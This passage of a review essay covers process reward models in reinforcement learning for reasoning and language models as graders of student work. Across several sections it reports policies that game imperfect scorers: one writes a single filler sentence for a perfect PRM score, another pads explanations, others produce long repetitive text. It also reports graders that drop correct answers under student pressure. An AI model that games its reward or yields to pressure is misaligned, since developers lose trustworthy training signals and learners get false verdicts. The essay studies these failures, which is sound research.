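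Answer checks on 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented the late collapse. The gain in accuracy is harder to assess because, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, almost all of the lead came from one test, AMC23, where the combined reward reached 82.5% and the other two rewards reached 60.0%. On the remaining four tests, all three rewards averaged between 45 and 46%. The combined reward also led on the other two models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

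*Logs of PURE*, the project's training records, shows that the summed version trained stably and averaged 51.2% when all 8,000 problems had answer checks. It had collapsed when only 800 did. Summing the step scores therefore seems most dangerous when there are few answer checks to correct it.

Answer checks did not always prevent a collapse either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. After 360 updates, the policy began to write long, repetitive responses, and training collapsed within five more updates. These responses passed the answer check because they still reached the right answer, and the PRM's training data contained nothing like them.

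### A perfect score for one sentence

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They ran the experiment with two PRMs, each time using a single step's score instead of summing the scores. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM detects errors, so they used its lowest step score.

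| PRM | Reward during training | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% | Elaborate but faulty solutions |
| Qwen | Reached 1.0 within 100 updates | Fell to 0% | One opening sentence |

The sentence was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." It contains no error, so a scorer that checks only for errors has no basis for marking it down. The Qwen PRM is one of the better PRMs at finding mistakes, but that ability doesn't help it score a sentence that has none. Andes similarly marked true but useless equations green.

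The Skywork run is harder to interpret, because the policy did write solutions. To find out how much of the higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which were problems the policy had not trained on, without changing the mathematics. If the policy had learned to reason better, the score should have stayed about the same.

| Solutions | Average score |
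|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording the trained policy's solutions removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the drop probably doesn't come from rewording itself. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions as well would have made this clearer.

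The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because a reworded solution keeps its length, layout and equations, and any of these may raise the PRM's score. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so there is little sign that the policy learned much mathematics.

The conditions were also very unfavourable. With only 30 problems, 3–4% is about one problem. A model this small can hardly solve any of them, so it had few ways to raise its score through correct reasoning, and no outcome reward penalised wrong answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning, but two PRMs and one small policy are weak evidence for such a general claim. Still, the problem isn't confined to this setting, since a larger model in PURE, with thousands of easier problems, eventually exploited its PRM too.

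The tutors' record in schools suggested that step scores would rise faster than the ability to reason. This happened in both experiments, and the effect was much stronger than in classrooms, where students spent little of their time gaming the tutor. The policy trained on the Qwen PRM ended up only gaming its step scores.

### Training with an exact scorer

These failures could come from rewarding the reasoning at all, or from mistakes in the scorer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, separated the two causes with a task in which a set of rules decides whether to allow or block a request, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy has to explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. Because the rules are a program, another program can work out exactly which features those were and grade the explanation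 exactly.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with the exact grader and with several flawed ones, and measured the true quality of its explanations throughout. On new sets of rules, the model scored 0.731 before this training:

| Reward | Score given by the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grader | Same as the true score | 0.871 |
| Grader that ignores superfluous reasons | 0.940 | 0.667 |
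| Decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The second grader checked that the named features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise extra ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features where three were enough. SQL-Tutor similarly accepted errors that none of its constraints covered. The decision-only reward failed because almost every response soon got full marks, which left nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 updates.

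Rewarding the reasons therefore helped when the grader was exact, and did harm when the grader was lenient about something the policy could easily do more of. Random grading errors were less damaging, though they weakened the training signal. A language model acting as judge did about as well as the exact grader. The task is narrow, and the grader scores a list of reasons instead of a chain of steps. The lenient grader did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the amount of harm varied.

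### Why DeepSeek dropped PRMs

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a leading reasoning model, lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
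- Training on a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

These problems correspond closely to granularity, coverage and brittleness, although DeepSeek arrived at them without referring to tutors. The report gives no figures for the PRM experiments, so we can't tell how badly they went. DeepSeek also writes that its failures don't show that PRMs can't work, and it still considers PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. In large-scale training, though, DeepSeek found the benefit too small to justify the extra computation.

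DeepSeek instead rewarded right answers and a required format, both of which simple rules can check. With that reward, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek found that training too long with learned scorers of whole responses could also lead to reward hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, to make the model more helpful and harmless.

### Using step scores when answer checks run out

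Answer checks have a weakness of their own. DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each solution with the others the policy wrote for the same problem. If rᵢ is the reward for solution i, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If the solutions are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. For G independent solutions, each right with probability p, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, which is 66% for eight solutions and a 5% chance of success.

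*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only when every solution in the group is wrong. If some are right, it uses only the answer check. The LISP tutor had a similar fallback but in the opposite order, using its rules first and then test cases.

The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
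| Answer checks only | 24.8% |
| PRM only, product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, but only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit comes from restricting when the PRM's scores count. That restriction alone raised the product from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's more elaborate step rewards added about one more point. An improved version of GRPO that used only answer checks also reached 26.6%. The abstract reports relative gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. In percentage points, the average gains over ordinary GRPO were 3.0 and 1.6.

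VeriGate still adds up the scores of future steps, so a longer solution can get a higher total. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a bonus shared equally by all the solutions in a group has no effect, because the method subtracts the group's average. The proof doesn't cover a bonus that only padded solutions receive, but the restriction at least limits how often the policy could benefit from such a bonus.

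They also scored the trained models' solutions with a PRM that had played no part in training, which is the kind of independent test that the tutors' experience called for:

| Trained with | Qwen PRM (used in training) | Math-Shepherd's PRM (not used) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the Qwen PRM's scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first model had learned to get high scores from one particular PRM. VeriGate's solutions scored higher with the second PRM, which Agrawal and colleagues take as a sign of better reasoning. They may be right, but both models were almost always wrong on these problems.

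### Grading the reasoning behind right answers

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses groups in which every answer is right, which become more common as a policy improves. As the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of solutions with zero advantage grew from about 40% to 69%, and accuracy stopped rising.

PAPO asks a language model to grade the reasoning as 0, 0.5 or 1, but only for solutions with the right answer. It calculates one advantage from the answers and another from these grades, and adds them together. Here is an invented group of four solutions:

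| Answer | Grade for reasoning | Advantage from answer | Advantage from grade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Right | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | None | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | None | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The grader scores only solutions with correct answers, so making a wrong solution look convincing doesn't help. If all four answers are right, the grades still separate good solutions from careless ones.

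On OlympiadBench, the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 46.3% with answer checks alone and at 51.3% with PAPO. Multiplying the answer reward by the grade gave only 46.7%. When the grade was the only reward, accuracy reached 44.0% after 300 updates, but the responses then kept getting longer. Accuracy eventually fell to 2.4%, while the average grade reached its maximum of 1.0. By then the model was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

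Across five models and six tests, PAPO beat answer checks alone in 28 of 30 comparisons. Tan and colleagues call their grader a PRM, but it gives one grade to a whole solution and is also given a reference solution. Their results therefore support judging the reasoning as well as the answer, but provide little evidence about judging it one step at a time.

### A case where step rewards did better alone

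In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026), Palandye, Glick and Kaul found that step rewards alone could beat outcome rewards. They trained a very small Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K and scored its steps with a rule rather than a PRM. The rule counted a step as correct if its result matched a calculation in the reference solution. The reward was the share of correct steps, with a penalty for solutions that were too long.

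| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

This scorer is closer to a model-tracing tutor than to a PRM, and fluent wording can't raise its score. The last calculation in a reference solution is usually the answer, so the step reward already contained much of the outcome reward. A weak model benefits because it can get some reward for a solution that goes wrong halfway.

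The reasoning didn't improve along with the accuracy. On 45 questions examined more closely, 22% of the steps-only model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% of the answer-only model's. The steps-only solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. The paper's abstract states the opposite on both points, but these figures come from its detailed results. The gap is uncertain with so few questions, but a model can evidently learn to produce the expected intermediate numbers without connecting them properly.

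### What training methods use now

For mathematics and code, the usual reward in 2026 is still an outcome reward, according to the August survey by Yang and colleagues. GRPO remains one of the most widely used algorithms, partly because it doesn't need a second large model to estimate the baseline. Researchers still work on step scores, but the methods that have used them most successfully let the answer check override them, as VeriGate does and, more loosely, PAPO.

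Many tasks, including creative writing and much of the work that AI agents do, have no answer to check, so developers rely on learned reward models, written rubrics and language models acting as judges. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. PURE's developers had the answers to the problems, so they could see that their model was failing. For an essay or a long research task, developers may have no such answers to compare with the score.

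## Language models that mark students' work

Rule-based tutors and language models can both mark a student's algebra, so researchers can give the same steps to both. Language models are appealing because they respond to an equation, a paragraph or a program in whatever form the student writes it, without the rules that made the older tutors so expensive. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested DeepTutor on university material from five broad disciplines.

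It is harder to tell whether the verdicts are as reliable. Real students' work is sensitive data, so much of the evidence comes from solutions that language models wrote while playing the role of students.

### Finding the first mistake

Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, had teachers mark the first wrong step in 1,002 wrong solutions that GPT-3.5 had written for GSM8K problems. They mixed in correct solutions and asked language models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3 70B scored 0.56 on its own and 0.70 with a reference solution, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.42 and 0.61. The reference helped GPT-3.5 much more with the simpler task of judging whether a solution was wrong than with finding the first wrong step, probably because it could compare the final answers.

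Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave the same wrong solutions to six models, along with 2,077 from PRM800K. In one condition, the model first rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method, changing only what was needed to make it correct. The table shows how often three of the models located the first mistake:

| Model and source of solutions | Student's solution only | With reference solution | With rewritten reference |
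|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, PRM800K | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro, GSM8K | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro, PRM800K | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, GSM8K | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, PRM800K | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Choosing a step at random would be right 18.3% of the time on the GSM8K solutions and 9.5% on the PRM800K ones. LearnLM, which Google built for teaching, did best without a reference. The Qwen model was good at solving these problems but poor at marking solutions to them. When it rewrote a solution, it often kept the student's first mistake and added false statements later to reach the reference answer. Across the six models, solving a problem correctly was only weakly related to finding the mistake in someone else's solution.

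Newer models are much better at noticing mistakes. The 2026 paper *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, on existing tutoring conversations. It reports that they identified the mistake in 91.5 to 100% of cases and located it in 72.5 to 78%, though an automatic evaluator produced these scores.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in a bridge. A program generated the student solutions and planted one of two kinds of error in some of them. One kind reversed the signs in an equation for turning forces. The models caught 90.4 to 100% of the planted errors. Planted errors of two known kinds are easier to find than the confused working of a real student, but the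 best models no longer score as low as models did in 2024.

### Marking actions inside existing tutors

Weitekamp and colleagues compared language models with rule-based tutors more directly. They took points partway through problems in existing tutors and asked four models whether a particular next action was correct. They treated the tutor's verdict as the right answer. Only the Apprentice tutors, which teach college algebra, had student records, with about 15,000 logged transactions. For the other tutors, the tutors themselves supplied the correct actions. A language model supplied additional wrong actions for every tutor.

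In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of correct actions that the model accepted, and the second is the percentage of wrong actions that it rejected:

| Model | Example-tracing tutors | Apprentice tutors | OATutor (mostly one-step problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 / 36 | 87 / 47 | 80 / 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81 / 25 | 88 / 22 | 92 / 11 |
| GPT-4o | 28 / 43 | 75 / 50 | 71 / 39 |
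| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 60 / 31 | 82 / 49 | 91 / 17 |

If a scorer answered at random, its two percentages would add up to about 100, however often it accepted an action. On the Apprentice tutors, the sums are between about 110 and 133, so the models could distinguish right actions from wrong ones to some extent, but each accepted at least half of the wrong actions. On the example-tracing tutors, only Haiku's sum is above 100, by just 6 points.

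GPT-4o rejected 72% of the correct actions in the example-tracing tutors. Those tutors sometimes allow dozens of correct next actions, while the Apprentice tutors allow one or two. This fits the expectation that learned scorers will reject valid but unusual steps. GPT-4o may instead have misunderstood the screen, which it saw as structured text, and not known which box or button an action referred to.

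The comparison also assumes the tutor is always right, so a language model was marked wrong for accepting a student's valid line if the tutor's rules didn't cover it. All four models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested five GPT models on problems from the same algebra tutors. The models got 85.5% of final answers right overall, ranging from 74.5% for GPT-4 to 97.3% for GPT-4o. When evaluators posed as students and asked for help, only 56.6% of the conversations were free of errors. One error was enough to fail a conversation, so the error rate per reply could be fairly low. For example, if a conversation had ten replies and each had an independent 5.5% chance of containing an error, about 57% of conversations would have none.

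### Correct work that a model rejects

A rule-based tutor's verdict doesn't depend on how confident the student sounds. Apostolakis and colleagues tested whether this is also true of language models by giving them flawless solutions with a message in which the student insisted that the answer was wrong, said that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed with it, and asked where the mistake was. The researchers counted only problems that a model had already solved correctly on its own. The most reliable model rejected the correct solution in 1.6% of these cases, and the least reliable in 50%.

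The test did not include a neutral question for comparison, so the models might have rejected some of this work without the pressure. Still, a student who doubts correct work particularly needs an accurate verdict, and some of these models reject that work about half the time. Model-tracing tutors did not have this weakness, because nothing a student said could make them reject a correct line.

Language models also reject some correct work much as a rule-based tutor does when it lacks a rule. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a model's feedback on answers to statistics exam tasks and found no errors in 93% of it. The paper's counts imply that roughly 3% of the feedback on correct answers contained errors, compared with 11% of the feedback on wrong answers. Some exam questions supplied an intermediate value for students who had not managed the previous question.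 In several cases, the model did not take this value into account and treated an answer based on it as wrong.

A tutor can also accept a student's method but steer them away from it, as the LISP tutor did with students who wanted to count up. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) used 150 programming problems, each with three valid solutions, and simulated students who proposed one of the three. Four open-weight models supported the student's approach, or gave advice that suited any approach, in only 28 to 59% of conversations. Redirecting a student doesn't mark the work wrong, and it can be good teaching if the student's method is slow. But once a simulated student had finished, the models often stayed with the existing method even when a better one was available.

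The habit seems to be trainable. Before fine-tuning, one of the models, Gemma 4 12B, supported 51% of students who reasoned correctly about their approach and 42% of those whose reasoning was flawed. Cen and Sonkar fine-tuned it on example conversations, which raised these figures to 52–61% and 60–62% respectively, depending on the version.

### Estimating what a student knows

The outer loop of a tutor needs an estimate of mastery as well as verdicts on steps. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, compared a language model with deep knowledge tracing (DKT), in which a small neural network learns from students' past answers to predict whether the next one will be right. They used about 450,000 answers from 7,981 students of ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, and tested the models on students whose records they had kept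 out of training:

| Measure | DKT | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the next answer | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers that it predicted | 64% | 20% | 64% |
| Average change in the estimate between attempts at a skill | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 41% | 50% | 45% |
| Training time | 51 seconds | None | 198 hours |

The fine-tuned model's estimates moved in larger jumps and often in the wrong direction, falling after a right answer or rising after a wrong one. One student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers. The model's estimate rose after the first, fell to 50% after the second and rose to 85% after the third.

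DKT's estimates moved in the wrong direction 41% of the time, a high rate given that a coin toss would give 50%, though Hooshyar and colleagues describe them as stable and correct in direction. The study did not test Bayesian knowledge tracing, which, with sensible parameters, never lowers an estimate after a right step. DKT improved more steadily than the fine-tuned Llama over a student's record. Among students whose answers seldom switched between right and wrong, DKT's error rate fell from 30% early in the record to 12% late, while the Llama's fell from 36% to 18% in the middle, then rose to 25%.

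This was a small language model, and it was given question numbers and skill names but not the questions, so it could not apply the mathematics it had learned in training. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset of 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students that includes the full text of each question and what the student wrote. Four larger models predicted the next answer for 500 of the students and were right 52.3 to 56.2% of the time. Always predicting a correct answer would have been right 51.3% of the time.

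The models performed about the same whether they were given 50 earlier answers or 400. They also tended to predict success too often. Llama 3.3 70B was right 85.4% of the time when the student succeeded but only 12.6% of the time when the student failed, so it would have missed most of the students who needed help.

The design of the test partly explains the low scores. Worden and colleagues divided each record into groups of ten answers and usually took one right and one wrong answer from each group. Strong and weak students therefore both got about half of the test questions right, so a model gained little by identifying the strong students. A dedicated tracing model might also have scored low, but the study used only simple baselines for comparison.

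Neither study compared the estimates with a separate test of what students knew, and Beck and Chang's reading data had shown that good predictions don't guarantee accurate estimates.

Many language-model tutors don't estimate students' mastery. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 studies and found an explicit model of the learner in 20. In 14 of those, the tutor used the model to choose what to do next. DeepTutor keeps written notes on each student's recurring confusions instead of mastery scores. These notes can record why a student goes wrong, which a single probability can't, but Zhao and colleagues tested DeepTutor with simulated students.

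A model given information about a student may not use it. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Borchers and Shou had three language models respond to 75 situations from a real tutoring system. Borchers and Shou then removed one piece of information at a time, such as the tutor's hint or the student's mistakes. Only removing the mistakes clearly changed the responses.

### Letting a program check and a language model explain

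With language models, tutor designers don't have to anticipate every step or restrict what students can type, but the models still accept wrong steps and reject right ones. Several designs therefore use a program to decide whether the work is correct and the language model for tasks it does well. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) proposes that a tutor compile, run and test a student's code to decide whether it is correct, and use the model only to put the result into words. The LISP tutor, by contrast, used test cases only as a fallback.

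*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) divides the checking of steps in a similar way. A program first rejects steps that can't be calculated or have inconsistent units, then a learned scorer judges whether the remaining steps apply the right principle to the right quantities. Andes needed a second check for a similar reason.

Some evidence suggests that separating the verdict from the explanation helps, even when a language model does both. Daheim and colleagues had a model describe the student's error before a separate call wrote the reply. Teachers rated 62.5% of these replies (25 of 40) as correct, compared with 37.5% (15 of 40) when GPT-3.5 replied directly. The teachers often disagreed with one another and rated only 45% of the human tutors' replies as correct, so the ratings are a rough guide at best. The benefit also depended on an accurate description of the error. When Llama 3 70B wrote the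 descriptions, 71% of replies were correct if the description was right and 33% if it was wrong.

*DICE* (2026) adds a separate check before the tutor accepts an answer. Its verifier has a reference answer and can return "unclear" as well as "correct" or "incorrect". This restores the neutral response that VanLehn described as an option for rule-based tutors.

Evidence from real students is scarcer. Apostolakis and colleagues cite a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved practice scores but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that had verified solutions and gave guidance instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Because the trial introduced the solutions and the guidance together, we can't tell how much the verified solutions contributed. The result with unrestricted access resembles hint abuse in the older tutors.

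The outer loop can also be a separate program. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high-school trial in which Chung and colleagues paired a language-model tutor with a reinforcement-learning system that chose the practice problems. These students did better on an unassisted final exam than students who had the same tutor but a fixed sequence of problems.

Some hybrids still need people to catalogue students' mistakes, which language models were supposed to make unnecessary. Jin, Dass and Goel (2026), in *From Explanation to Diagnosis*, add a catalogue of wrong quiz answers to an AI coach for an online graduate course. For each answer, the catalogue lists the mistaken belief behind it and the help to offer, based on the instructor's notes. The coach can then look up a diagnosis instead of inventing one, but like the old bug libraries, the catalogue covers only the mistakes that someone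 has written down.
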